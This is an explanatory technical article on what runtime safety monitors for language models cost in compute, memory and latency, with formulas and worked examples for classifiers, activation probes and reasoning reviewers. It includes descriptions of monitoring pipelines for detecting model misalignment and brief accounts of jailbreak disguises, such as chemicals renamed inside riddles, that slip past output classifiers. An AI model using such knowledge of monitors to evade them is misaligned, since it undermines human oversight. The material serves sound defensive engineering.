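# What runtime safety monitors cost in compute, memory and latency, and how to estimate it

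## What a runtime safety monitor does and what it consumes

A runtime safety monitor checks a machine-learning model, called the *host model*, while it is in use. The monitor examines the model's inputs, its outputs or the numbers it computes in between. A failed check triggers a response, such as a chatbot declining to answer, a reviewer being notified or a car braking. Developers add monitors because training does not prevent every failure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) notes that current methods of teaching language models to reject harmful requests are not robust enough. Vision models can be wrong with high confidence (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, 2024), so their own confidence scores are a poor way to detect errors.

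The amount of computation a safety monitor needs varies enormously. Kramár and colleagues warn that sending every conversation to a second language model about as capable as the host could double the cost of the service, while a small classifier that reuses numbers the host has already computed adds almost nothing. Much of the difference comes from where the monitor attaches to the host, and understanding why requires knowing how a language model answers a request.

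### One request through a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. A server handles each request in two phases. During *prefill*, the host model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel. During *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next step.

The model avoids starting from scratch at every step by keeping a *key-value cache*. For each token so far, every attention layer (the part of the network that relates a token to the ones before it) stores two sets of numbers, the keys and the values, and later steps read them back. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how servers manage this memory, give its size for one request:

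cache size in bytes = 2 × L × H × D × S × b

L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads in each layer (parallel units with their own keys and values), D the length of each head's vectors, S the number of tokens in the cache, and b the bytes per number. A 70-billion-parameter model in the style of Llama 3.1 has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and vectors of length 128, and stores each number in 2 bytes. Its cache takes 320 KiB per token. A prompt of 128K tokens therefore fills about 40 GiB, half the memory of an H100, a common data-centre processor.

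The speed of prefill is limited by arithmetic. Memory traffic limits decode because each step has to read the model's full weights and the growing cache to produce a single token, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force and not yet a standard. A little extra arithmetic during decode can therefore take less time than its operation count suggests, but the same isn't true of extra memory reads.

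Servers reduce this problem by *batching*, which means running many users' requests through the model together so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. *Prefill-Decode Aggregation or Disaggregation?* (2025) describes *continuous batching*, in which requests enter and leave the batch as they arrive and finish, so none has to wait for the longest answer in the group. Memory limits the size of the batch because every request needs its own cache. *Stream2LLM* (2026) explains that when memory runs short, the server must either limit the batch or interrupt requests to free some. Anything else in the processor's memory, including a monitor, reduces the number of requests that can fit in a batch.

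### Where the monitors attach

An *input filter* adds one classifier pass over the prompt. This need not delay the response. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a design that sends the prompt to the host model and the monitor at the same time, and the surrounding software can end the conversation once the monitor returns its verdict.

A *streaming output classifier* checks each token or group of tokens as the host model generates its answer. Checking every token leaves little time for each check. In the latency tests in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a host model with 8 billion parameters emitted a token every 9.8 milliseconds, and one with 70 billion parameters emitted a token every 99.2 milliseconds. A 50-millisecond check on every token would keep pace with the larger model but fall far behind the smaller one.

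Output classifiers that process only the answer can miss harm that depends on the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Anthropic's earlier safeguards in which the prompt gives chemicals poetic names inside a riddle, so an answer that uses those names looks innocent without the riddle. The paper's remedy is an *exchange classifier*, which judges each stretch of output together with the input that produced it. This gives the classifier more text to process, although it can cache the prompt instead of reprocessing it. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of input and output classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now processed the outputs. With it in place, people paid to attack the system found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per query.

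Input filters, output classifiers and exchange classifiers are usually *external classifiers*, separate models that read text. An *activation probe* reads the host model's *activations* instead, the vectors of numbers that the network computes internally on the way to its output. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, write the simplest kind as

score = w₀ + z · w

where z is the activation vector, w a list of learned weights of the same length, and w₀ a constant. For a vector of 5,000 numbers that means 5,000 multiplications and about as many additions.

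A probe adds little computation only if it uses activations from the host model's own run. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) states this assumption alongside its claim of massive savings. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) report that a text monitor with 4 billion parameters needed roughly 760,000 times the added computation of a probe on the host's activations. That ratio no longer applies if the conversation has to be replayed through another model to obtain activations, because this requires a full extra pass.

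A *reasoning model* can review content against a written policy, generating its reasoning before it gives a verdict. This adds a prefill over the policy and content, followed by a decode for the reasoning and verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool of this type. Small, fast classifiers select the content for it to review, an arrangement called a *cascade*.

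*Rule-based checks* are among the monitors that use the fewest resources. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a mobile robot in a factory compares its braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle its laser detects, which adds little more than one comparison. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) build rule-based monitors for language models from an average of three or four logic gates. The gates read a handful of yes-or-no features, and part of a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracts those features from the host model's activations. The gates need almost no compute, so most of the monitor's compute goes to extracting the features.

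The last kind of monitor, the *out-of-distribution detector*, is used mostly in vision. It flags inputs unlike the host model's training data, such as an image of a dog crossing the road when the model has no category for dogs. Depending on the design, it reads the raw image, the host's hidden layers or its output scores. Reading output scores adds minimal computation and memory, according to Ferreira and colleagues, while reading hidden layers can add a great deal, and more with every layer read. They also caution that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting errors, because some unfamiliar images are harmless and the host can fail on ordinary ones.

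### Four resources that do not move together

Each of these monitors uses four resources. *Computation* is the amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of numbers neural networks use, while FLOP per second is a measure of speed. *Memory* holds the monitor's weights and working data, and an external classifier that is itself a language model may also need its own key-value cache. *User-visible delay* is the extra time someone waits. *Serving capacity* is the traffic that a given set of machines can handle while still answering quickly enough.

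An operator who loses capacity to a monitor has to spend more money and energy, renting and powering extra machines to serve the same traffic. When Spanioli and David ran 1,000 of their small monitors beside a host model, the server kept 97 to 98% of its normal throughput and 99.8% of its key-value cache capacity. Making up the lost throughput would take roughly 2 to 3% more hardware. Published figures may be either *overhead*, the monitor's added resource use divided by that of the host alone, or *share*, the monitor's fraction of the combined total.

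A monitor can use a lot of one of the four resources and little of another. For example, a check that runs after the user has the answer adds no waiting time but still needs the same computation. *SentGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor that checks answers sentence by sentence, gives figures for a worked example. The average answer in the paper has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check takes 36 milliseconds.

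| When the checks run | Number of checks | Delay added to the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| After each chunk, while the host waits | 16 | 576 ms |
| After each chunk, while the host writes the next one | 16 | 36 ms |
| After the user has the whole answer | 16 | none |

The middle row assumes that the host needs at least 36 milliseconds to write a chunk, so the user waits only for the final check. This assumption is easy to meet, since an 8-billion-parameter model at 9.8 milliseconds a token would need 98 milliseconds to write ten tokens. The last row shows the effect of running the same checks later. OpenAI runs its reviewer asynchronously in some circumstances to keep the service responsive while retaining the ability to intervene. The drawback is that someone may read a harmful answer before the reviewer finishes checking it.

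Late checks that run on the same processors as the host model compete with other people's requests, so on a busy server those requests wait longer. Separate hardware avoids this delay but costs extra. A large reviewer model that checks one conversation in a hundred does little computation, but it usually has to stay in memory all day.

### Measures of speed and error

*Throughput* is output per unit of time across all users, measured in tokens or completed requests per second. It depends on load. NVIDIA's *Metrics*, part of the documentation for a benchmarking tool, explains that as simultaneous requests increase, total tokens per second rise until the processors are full, while each user gets tokens more slowly. A throughput figure is therefore hard to use unless the load is also reported.

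A streamed answer reaches the user in stages, so delay has several measures. *Time to first token* is the time from sending the request to receiving the first piece of the answer, including any queueing and prefill. *Inter-token latency* is the gap between one token and the next during decode. *End-to-end latency* is the time from sending the request to receiving the last token.

A monitor can barely change one of these measures while greatly increasing another. Suppose an operator withholds the whole answer until it passes a single 36-millisecond check. End-to-end latency rises by only 36 milliseconds, but the user sees nothing until the end, so time to first token becomes the time for the entire answer. For 160 tokens at 9.8 milliseconds each, that is about 1.6 seconds, excluding queueing and prefill. Gaikwad notes more generally that time to first token equals end-to-end latency whenever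 the answer does not stream.

Engineers also report *p99 latency*, the delay that 99% of requests stay under, because averages can obscure long delays that affect only a few requests. Suppose a service sends 2% of its requests to a slow reviewer, which adds two seconds to each. The average delay rises by only 40 milliseconds, but p99 latency can rise by as much as two seconds because the slow group is larger than the 1% that p99 leaves out.

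Figures for a monitor's compute, memory and latency should also be reported with its error rates. Most monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the operator. The *false-positive rate* is the fraction of harmless items that set off the alarm, and the *detection rate* is the fraction of harmful items that do. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. The monitor's *operating point* is the threshold and the two rates that result from it.

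A threshold chosen on one set of examples may not give the same false-positive rate on another. Guan and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false positives on one set, then tested the monitors on a different one. The text monitor Qwen3Guard detected 96.8% of harmful answers with 5.6% false positives. A probe that averages activations over the whole text detected 98.6%, but with 19.0% false positives.

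That difference matters because each alarm causes a refusal, triggers a second check or takes up a person's time. At 19%, a million harmless exchanges would produce 190,000 alarms. The production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of its traffic, or 500 in a million. The comparison is rough, because the probe's test cases came from a safety dataset and are probably harder than everyday chat, but the extra alarms from a gap that wide can outweigh the compute a probe saves.

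## Choosing the baseline and deciding what counts

Companies make different accounting choices about whether the compute spent on false alarms counts towards a monitor's overhead. Two operators running identical monitors could report different percentages because they divide by different baselines or leave out different items. Estimating overhead therefore starts with choosing a baseline and deciding which resource use to attribute to the monitor.

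### Overhead and share

Call the host model's own compute H and the compute the monitor adds M. Then

overhead = M / H

share = M / (H + M)

To convert one into the other:

share = overhead / (1 + overhead)

overhead = share / (1 − share)

The two are almost equal for a small monitor and move apart as the monitor grows.

| Overhead | Share |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 23.7% | 19.2% |
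| 50% | 33.3% |
| 100% | 50.0% |
| 500% | 83.3% |

When compute limits a service, overhead is the extra hardware an operator needs to keep serving the same traffic, and share is the fraction of traffic the operator loses without adding hardware. At an overhead of 23.7%, the operator can either add 23.7% more processors or serve 19.2% fewer requests.

Overhead is easier to use than share of the total when a service has several monitors, because overheads against the same host add up. Two monitors with 20% overhead each have a combined overhead of 40%. Their shares of the total can't be added this way, since each would have a share of 16.7% if it were the only monitor, but together they have 28.6%.

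Converting a share of total compute to an overhead can narrow the gap between two well-known company figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first generation of input and output classifiers, reports an inference overhead of 23.7% relative to the host model. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of "total compute" in some recent launches. If that total includes the safety reasoning, 16% is a share and is equivalent to an overhead of 19.0%, which reduces the gap from 7.7 to 4.7 percentage points.

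However, OpenAI does not define the total. If it means the host's compute alone, the overhead is 16%. If it also covers unrelated work, the overhead on the host is more than 19%. It is also unclear whether "safety reasoning" includes the small classifiers that choose what the reasoning model reviews. The 16% figure is the top of a range, and it may not describe a service that has been running for a year. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and relatively large amounts of compute for applying them, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.

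### What the denominator covers

Even a clearly labelled overhead depends on the host and on how the operator runs the monitor. Anthropic reduced its overhead by training the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation also assumes optimisations such as prompt caching, and the same classifiers could have a higher overhead without it.

The same monitor has a lower percentage overhead when the host model uses more compute. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the successor system's overhead at roughly 1% "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", although the refusal rate in the same announcement comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 50% increase that Cunningham and colleagues give for their exchange classifier is relative to the old monitor's overhead. If that overhead was 23.7%, the new monitor's would be about 36%, whereas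 adding 50 to 23.7 would give 73.7%, about twice the correct figure.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the newest percentage from a company. It estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored". The estimate follows OpenAI's expansion of monitoring for its research models in the summer of 2026. Activation probes run on every token the model generates and pass possible problems to a series of increasingly compute-intensive automated investigators. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI required this monitoring for tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries things and receives rewards) on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It also required monitoring whenever its newer model Astra used tools.

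Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the 20% as an addition to the monitored compute, which makes it an overhead. It applies only to monitored inference. If monitored inference were 30% of the compute OpenAI used, monitoring would add 6% to the company's total. OpenAI did not disclose the real fraction, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

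The 20% figure is easy to misread. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first describes it correctly, as relative to the monitored workloads, but then refers to dedicating a fifth of an advanced computing cluster to monitoring. Even a cluster that ran only monitored inference and its monitors would spend only a sixth of its compute on monitoring (0.2/1.2). A cluster used for training would probably spend a smaller share, since updating the model's weights takes compute that isn't inference.

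OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads. Its later post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the largest reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from the coding tool Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Reviewing everything with a language model should take considerably more compute than reviewing only what a probe flags, which may explain some of the variation.

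The 20% estimate doesn't apply to OpenAI's public services. The Next Web reports that, according to a company spokesperson, it reflects internal research. OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that it also monitors all tool-using inference in the model's external deployment, at "significant compute cost". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring covered frontier models in most internal and external settings by November 2026. The August estimate was based on a much narrower set of workloads.

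### Expenses that can fall outside the boundary

The obvious way to measure M is to meter the monitor itself. This misses any work the monitor causes elsewhere. A safer method is to run the same requests with and without the monitor and subtract:

overhead = (T − H) / H

where T is the total compute with the monitor in place.

Subtracting the baseline captures overhead that would otherwise look like ordinary use of the host. A longer system prompt (the standing instructions a service puts before each user's text) gives the host more text to process on every request. With repeated sampling, the host answers a request several times so that software can compare the answers. Neither method needs a separate monitor, so measuring only a monitor's usage would miss the overhead.

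False alarms create a similar problem if the service responds by generating a new answer. Suppose the host uses 100 units of compute on a set of requests and the monitor uses 20. False alarms on 5% of the requests make the host answer those again, which takes another 5 units for the host and 1 for the monitor. Someone who treats the second answers as normal traffic will divide 21 by 105 and still get 20%. But the total is now 126 units, compared with 100 without the monitor, so the overhead is 26%.

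Users who rephrase a question after a mistaken refusal also create extra traffic, which is harder to identify. This effect was probably small with Anthropic's first classifiers. Anthropic reports that they raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, so one retry per extra refusal would add about 0.4% to the number of requests.

Escalations are easy to leave out of an estimate when the second-stage reviewer runs on other machines or under another team's budget. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI also gives further review to a random 5% of the activity that its probes did not flag, to look for problems they missed. An estimate based only on the probes' alarms would omit this sample.

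*Shadow deployment* means running a new monitor on live traffic without letting it act, usually to measure its false alarms before launch. It takes as much compute as the finished monitor would, and the old monitor normally keeps running too. An operator who frequently replaces monitors may pay for two during much of the year.

Leaving training out of a comparison favours conventional classifiers, especially if the policy changes often. A conventional classifier needs thousands of labelled examples and has to be retrained when the policy changes. A reasoning model avoids this retraining but uses more compute for every check. OpenAI notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its reasoning model, so the training may be worthwhile. To include training in a per-request estimate, an operator can divide the training compute by the number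 of requests the classifier will handle before it is replaced.

Compute figures don't include human review. If a service flags 500 requests in a million and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one, every million requests take almost 17 hours of staff time. An alert can also stop other work. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Processors left idle during a pause still cost money, even though they perform no operations.

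### Defences that run on the host's own compute

These hidden costs vary widely between methods. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used six small open-weight models and a server with eight NVIDIA A6000 processors. To measure cost, they ran questions from Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations, and recorded tokens read and written, latency and energy. Some of the 11 defences are monitors in the usual sense, while others only change the prompt or make the host answer repeatedly.

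The results below are averages for Llama 3.1 8B, with latency and energy as multiples of the undefended model's.

| Defence | Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67 | 504 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPL | Rejects prompts with statistically unusual text | 77 | 544 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| LlamaGuard | Checks the answer with a second model | 789 | 502 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
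| ICD | Adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt | 120 | 408 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| PriorityGoal | Adds instructions that put safety first | 811 | 493 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Intention Analysis | Has the host analyse the user's intention first | 579 | 634 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| SmoothLLM | Has the host answer several altered copies of the prompt | 404 | 3,016 | 6.02 | 5.95 |

SmoothLLM multiplied latency and energy by about six on all six models, an overhead of roughly 500%. Almost all of the overhead comes from the host model generating additional answers, so an operator who measured only separate monitoring software would miss nearly all of it.

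LlamaGuard's overhead depends on the unit of measurement. The paper lists it with SmoothLLM as having the largest overhead, and it multiplied the number of input tokens by almost 12. But its latency and energy stayed within about 4% of the undefended figures on all five models with published results, probably because the added tokens were input, which prefill processes in parallel. A customer who pays per input token would still pay more.

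ICD had negative overhead because it shortened the answers, which reduced latency and energy use on every model. This is a real saving only if the shorter answers are as good. On Llama, accuracy on a set of health questions fell from 53% to 36% with ICD, although accuracy on school-level maths problems stayed at 81%. With PriorityGoal on Qwen2-7B, latency fell by 1%, but accuracy on the maths problems fell from 80% to 2%. Comparing overhead is of little use if the defended model can no longer do the same tasks, so task accuracy belongs next to the overhead figures.

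Zhang and colleagues caution that their absolute figures depend on the serving software, batch size and cache reuse, and recommend reading them as relative comparisons. The relative figures also depend on the length of the test questions. The average Llama prompt was 67 tokens long, so the 744 tokens that PriorityGoal added made it 12 times as long. The same text would make a 1,000-token prompt 1.7 times as long.

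### An illustrative deployment

A single example makes estimates of compute, memory and latency easier to compare. The deployment below is invented.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Host model | 70 billion parameters, dense, 80 layers, width 8,192 |
| Host weights | 16 bits each |
| Hardware | 320 GB of accelerator memory |
| Average request | 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens |
| Monitor | External classifier with 8 billion parameters |

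Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, mostly weights. A *dense* model uses all of them for every token, while some other designs use only some. The *width* is the length of the activation vector passed between layers, so a simple probe on one layer of this host would need 8,192 weights. *Accelerators* are processors built for this kind of arithmetic, and four with 80 GB each would provide the 320 GB.

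The baseline is the host answering the same requests with no monitor and no added safety instructions. The overhead covers all the accelerator work the monitor causes, including escalations and regenerated answers. It excludes training and human review, which an operator would need to budget for separately.

Token counts give a rough idea of which overheads matter here. If 1% of requests set off false alarms and the host generates a new answer for each, the average request gains 5 output tokens. A safety prompt as long as PriorityGoal's would add 744 tokens to each 1,500-token input. Prompt caching could avoid most of the repeated computation if every request began with the same safety text. Repeated sampling on the scale of SmoothLLM would raise the output from 500 tokens to about 3,000, and the host would still have to generate those tokens even if the prompt were cached.

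## Counting the extra computation and how it grows with model size

Before building a monitor, an engineer can estimate its extra computation from the sizes of the host model and the monitor, and the number of tokens each processes.

### Two operations per parameter

A transformer, the standard design for language models, consists mostly of large grids of weights. To process one token, the model multiplies almost every weight by an activation and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a dense model with N parameters needs

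FLOP per token ≈ 2N

The 70-billion-parameter host in the illustrative deployment needs about 140 billion FLOP per token, so an average request of 1,500 tokens takes about 210 trillion FLOP. The rule assigns the same FLOP count to every token in prefill and decode, although the time per token differs between the two.

Cunningham and colleagues use this approximation in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and leave out the attention term, which depends on the length of the conversation. In a model with L layers and width d, attention adds roughly 4LSd FLOP for a token that follows S others, half to compare the token with the stored keys and half to combine the stored values. At the end of an average request to the illustrative host, where S is 1,500, this comes to about 3.9 billion FLOP, or 2.8% of the 140 billion given by 2N. The term grows in proportion to S and equals 2N at around 53,000 tokens.

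### What a text classifier adds

An external classifier with M parameters needs 2M FLOP per token. If it processes each token once, the 2s cancel:

overhead ≈ M / N

For the illustrative deployment, that is 8/70, or 11.4%. The classifier adds 24 trillion FLOP to the host's 210 trillion.

The short formula only works if both models process the same number of tokens. Otherwise the token counts have to stay in:

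overhead ≈ (M × tokens the monitor processes) / (N × tokens the host processes)

| Text that the 8-billion-parameter classifier processes | Tokens | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Output only | 500 | 3.8% |
| Prompt only | 1,000 | 7.6% |
| Prompt and output | 1,500 | 11.4% |
| Prompt, output and a 700-token written policy | 2,200 | 16.8% |

Prompt caching would avoid most of the increase in the last row if the policy came first in the prompt. Small differences in token counts are harder to avoid. In the experiments of Guan and colleagues, the average interaction was 442 tokens long for the probes, 459 for one text monitor and 425 for another, but differences of about 4% hardly matter in an estimate this rough.

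Long conversations shift the result more, because attention makes up a larger share of a small model's computation than of a large one's. Suppose the classifier has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. By the 100,000th token of a conversation, attention has raised the host's computation to about 402 billion FLOP per token and the classifier's to about 68 billion. This raises the overhead on that token from 11.4% to 17%.

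A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. For computation, N should therefore count only the active parameters, the ones a token passes through. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion per token, as its name indicates. A dense 4-billion-parameter classifier monitoring this model has an overhead of about 133%, not the 13% that the total parameter count would give. Memory use still depends on the total parameter count.

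### What a probe adds

A linear probe takes about 2d FLOP per token for each layer it reads. A probe that reads every layer needs

FLOP per token ≈ 2Ld

With 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that is 1.3 million FLOP. Dividing by 140 billion gives an overhead of 0.0009%.

The host's width alone is enough for a quick estimate. In a conventional transformer layer, attention uses four weight grids of size d × d. The other main part, the feed-forward block, uses two grids of size d × 4d. Together they hold 12d² weights, so the whole model has about 12Ld². Then

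overhead ≈ 2Ld / (2 × 12Ld²) = 1 / (12d)

The formula gives 0.0010% for a width of 8,192, close to the direct calculation. It is less reliable for mixture-of-experts hosts, because their number of active parameters doesn't follow from the width in the same way.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the wrong model width in a worked example of this kind. It calculates that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, based on 46 layers and a width of 4,096. The multiplication is correct, but Oldfield and colleagues, who trained probes on the same model, give its width as 5,376. The 12Ld² rule also gives reason to doubt the printed dimensions, since a model with those dimensions would have only about 9 billion parameters.

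The layer count is probably wrong too. The usual figure for Gemma 3 27B is 62, and the model's configuration file gives the exact value. With 62 layers and the corrected width, the probe needs about 667,000 FLOP per token, 77% more than the published figure. If only the width is wrong, it needs about 495,000.

None of this changes the paper's conclusion. The paper compares the probe with Gemma 3 4B, which would need about 8 billion FLOP per token as a classifier. That is about 21,000 times the published figure for the probe and 12,000 times the corrected one. The probe adds about 0.001% to the compute of the 27-billion-parameter host model, while Gemma 3 4B would add about 15%.

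### How overhead changes as the host grows

The formulas give different predictions when the same service moves to a larger host. The hosts below are hypothetical dense models with widths typical of their size.

| Host parameters | Host width | Classifier fixed at 8 billion parameters | Classifier kept at 11.4% of the host | All-layer linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4,096 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.0020% |
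| 70 billion | 8,192 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 0.0010% |
| 400 billion | 16,384 | 2.0% | 11.4% | 0.0005% |

A fixed-size classifier's overhead, measured as a fraction of the host model's computation, is inversely proportional to the host's size. If the classifier grows in proportion to the host, that fraction stays constant, although the absolute amount of computation rises.

As the host model grows, the probe's overhead falls more slowly than the fixed classifier's because the probe grows too. Its weights grow with the host's width and depth, while the host's own weights grow with the depth and the square of the width. If width and depth increase by the same factor, a tenfold increase in the host's parameters roughly halves the overhead of an all-layer probe and reduces that of a single-layer probe to a bit more than a fifth of its earlier value. These overheads are already so small that the trend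 hardly affects a budget.

A company can scale the classifier with the host model by taking both from the same model family, as Anthropic did with its first classifiers. If the relative sizes of the two models stayed the same in a new generation, the classifier's computation would remain roughly the same percentage of the host's.

### Whether a small monitor stays good enough

The falling relative overhead of a fixed-size monitor is only a saving if the monitor still works on the larger host. It might not, because a more capable host may produce more elaborate disguises than the chemical riddles described earlier, and a small classifier may not detect them.

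At present, disguises of this kind make the host model considerably less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Two attacks that split up the request and obscured the answer reduced its accuracy to 32.3% and 49%. Based on the gap between these two results, the paper warns that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the host's ability. A stronger host might also lose less accuracy under the same attack, although the experiment covered only one model.

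The paper assumes that the choice of host model matters little. It compares an exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4 with an older pair of classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, and justifies the different hosts in a footnote by citing earlier work which found that the whole system's robustness depends mainly on the classifier's. This is a reasonable assumption for two hosts of similar ability, but the paper does not test it by putting one classifier in front of increasingly capable hosts.

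Guan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They ran the same two text monitors on responses from three hosts and measured AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful response above a randomly chosen safe one.

| Host that wrote the responses | Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | Fine-tuned monitor, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.978 | 0.968 |
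| Qwen3 reasoning model, 4 billion parameters | 0.916 | 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.996 | 0.995 |

Both monitors did best on the largest host, so a monitor still worked on a host eight times its size. But the three sets of responses differ in more than host size, and a 32-billion-parameter model from 2024 is far less capable than the systems companies now deploy. The attacks were also standard ones that nobody had adapted to the monitors.

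Probes may have an advantage here because they use the host's own representation of the text. Oldfield and colleagues trained probes on three Llama models and scored them by F1, which combines the fraction of harmful prompts caught with the fraction of alarms that are correct. The best test-set scores were 84.3 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 84.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 85.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The improvement is small, and it doesn't show how well probes would work on hosts hundreds of times larger.

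With so little direct evidence, an operator planning a larger host can budget for a range of overheads. Replacing the illustrative host with a 400-billion-parameter model would reduce the overhead to 2% if the old classifier remained adequate. If the classifier had to grow in proportion to the host, it would have about 46 billion parameters and the overhead would stay at 11.4%.

### Reading the same text again

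So far, we have assumed that the monitor processes each token once. A monitor that checks an answer while the host is still writing it may process the same tokens many times. Suppose it checks a 1,000-token output every 50 tokens and starts from the beginning each time. It reads 50 tokens, then 100, then 150, and so on up to 1,000. The 20 checks process 10,500 tokens in total, more than ten times the length of the output.

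For an output of n tokens with a check every k tokens, the total is

tokens read = (n / 2) × (n / k + 1)

Halving the interval therefore almost doubles the work, and doubling the output length almost quadruples it. An exchange classifier without a cache also has to reprocess the prompt at every check. In the illustrative deployment, the prompt is twice as long as the output, so most of the reprocessed tokens come from the prompt.

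| When the classifier checks the exchange | Tokens read without a cache | Overhead without a cache | Overhead with a cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 1,500 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Every 100 output tokens | 6,500 | 50% | 11.4% |
| Every 50 output tokens | 12,750 | 97% | 11.4% |
| Every 10 output tokens | 62,750 | 478% | 11.4% |
| Every output token | 625,250 | 4,764% | 11.4% |

A key-value cache eliminates the repetition. Cunningham and colleagues say that caching makes continuous checking feasible without significant overhead. It works because most language models process text in one direction, so what they compute for a token doesn't depend on later tokens. Some older classifiers use the whole text to compute the result for each token, so their results for early tokens change whenever the text grows, and this kind of cache can't help.

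Some classifiers need a question after the text, such as "Is the passage above harmful?" The monitor has to process the question at every check and then discard it, because the next piece of output goes where the question was. With a 30-token question and ten checks, the illustrative classifier would process 300 extra tokens per request, raising its overhead from 11.4% to 13.7% even with a cache.

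Probes avoid this problem because the host already computes new activations for each token, and the probe scores them once. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* smooths its scores with an exponential moving average, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight. This requires storing only one number between tokens.

### Monitors that write out their reasoning

A text classifier can give its verdict without writing anything. The 7-billion-parameter monitor that Guan and colleagues fine-tuned is a language model, but the software simply compares the probabilities it assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe" as the next token. If a monitor writes out its reasoning, each generated token takes another 2M FLOP:

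overhead ≈ M × (tokens read + tokens written) / (N × tokens the host processes)

If the illustrative classifier wrote 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, its overhead with a single check at the end of the answer would rise from 11.4% to 13.7%. With ten checks during the answer, it would write 3,000 tokens, and the overhead would be 34% even with the conversation cached.

Reasoning monitors are often much larger than 8 billion parameters. If a 70-billion-parameter model read the whole exchange and wrote 500 tokens about it, the overhead would be 133%. This overhead is the reason for sending such monitors only a small part of the traffic. An estimate also needs the average length of the reasoning, which can vary a lot with the difficulty of the case and the model's settings.

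### Reusing the host's layers

Some monitors use more computation than a linear probe but less than a separate model, because they reuse most of the host's computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested several in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). For one monitor, they copied the host's last layer and retrained the copy to detect harmful prompts. The host runs as usual up to the last layer, then the original layer continues with the answer while the copy produces the verdict. For a host with L layers, the copy adds about 1/L of the host's computation for every token it processes, or about 1.25% when L is 80.

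The study used a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family as the host and smaller models from the same family as conventional classifiers. The researchers trained every monitor on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The harmful part of the test set included around 4,000 disguised versions of dangerous questions and another 2,500 prompts from people who had successfully attacked other Claude models. The study mainly measured the detection rate across false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with extra weight on the low end because a production service can't tolerate many false alarms.

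| Monitor | Assumed overhead | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations averaged over the prompt | 0.1% | Worse than a classifier with 0.6% overhead |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead |
| Probe after a question added to the prompt | 3% | Between classifiers with 2% and 9% overhead |
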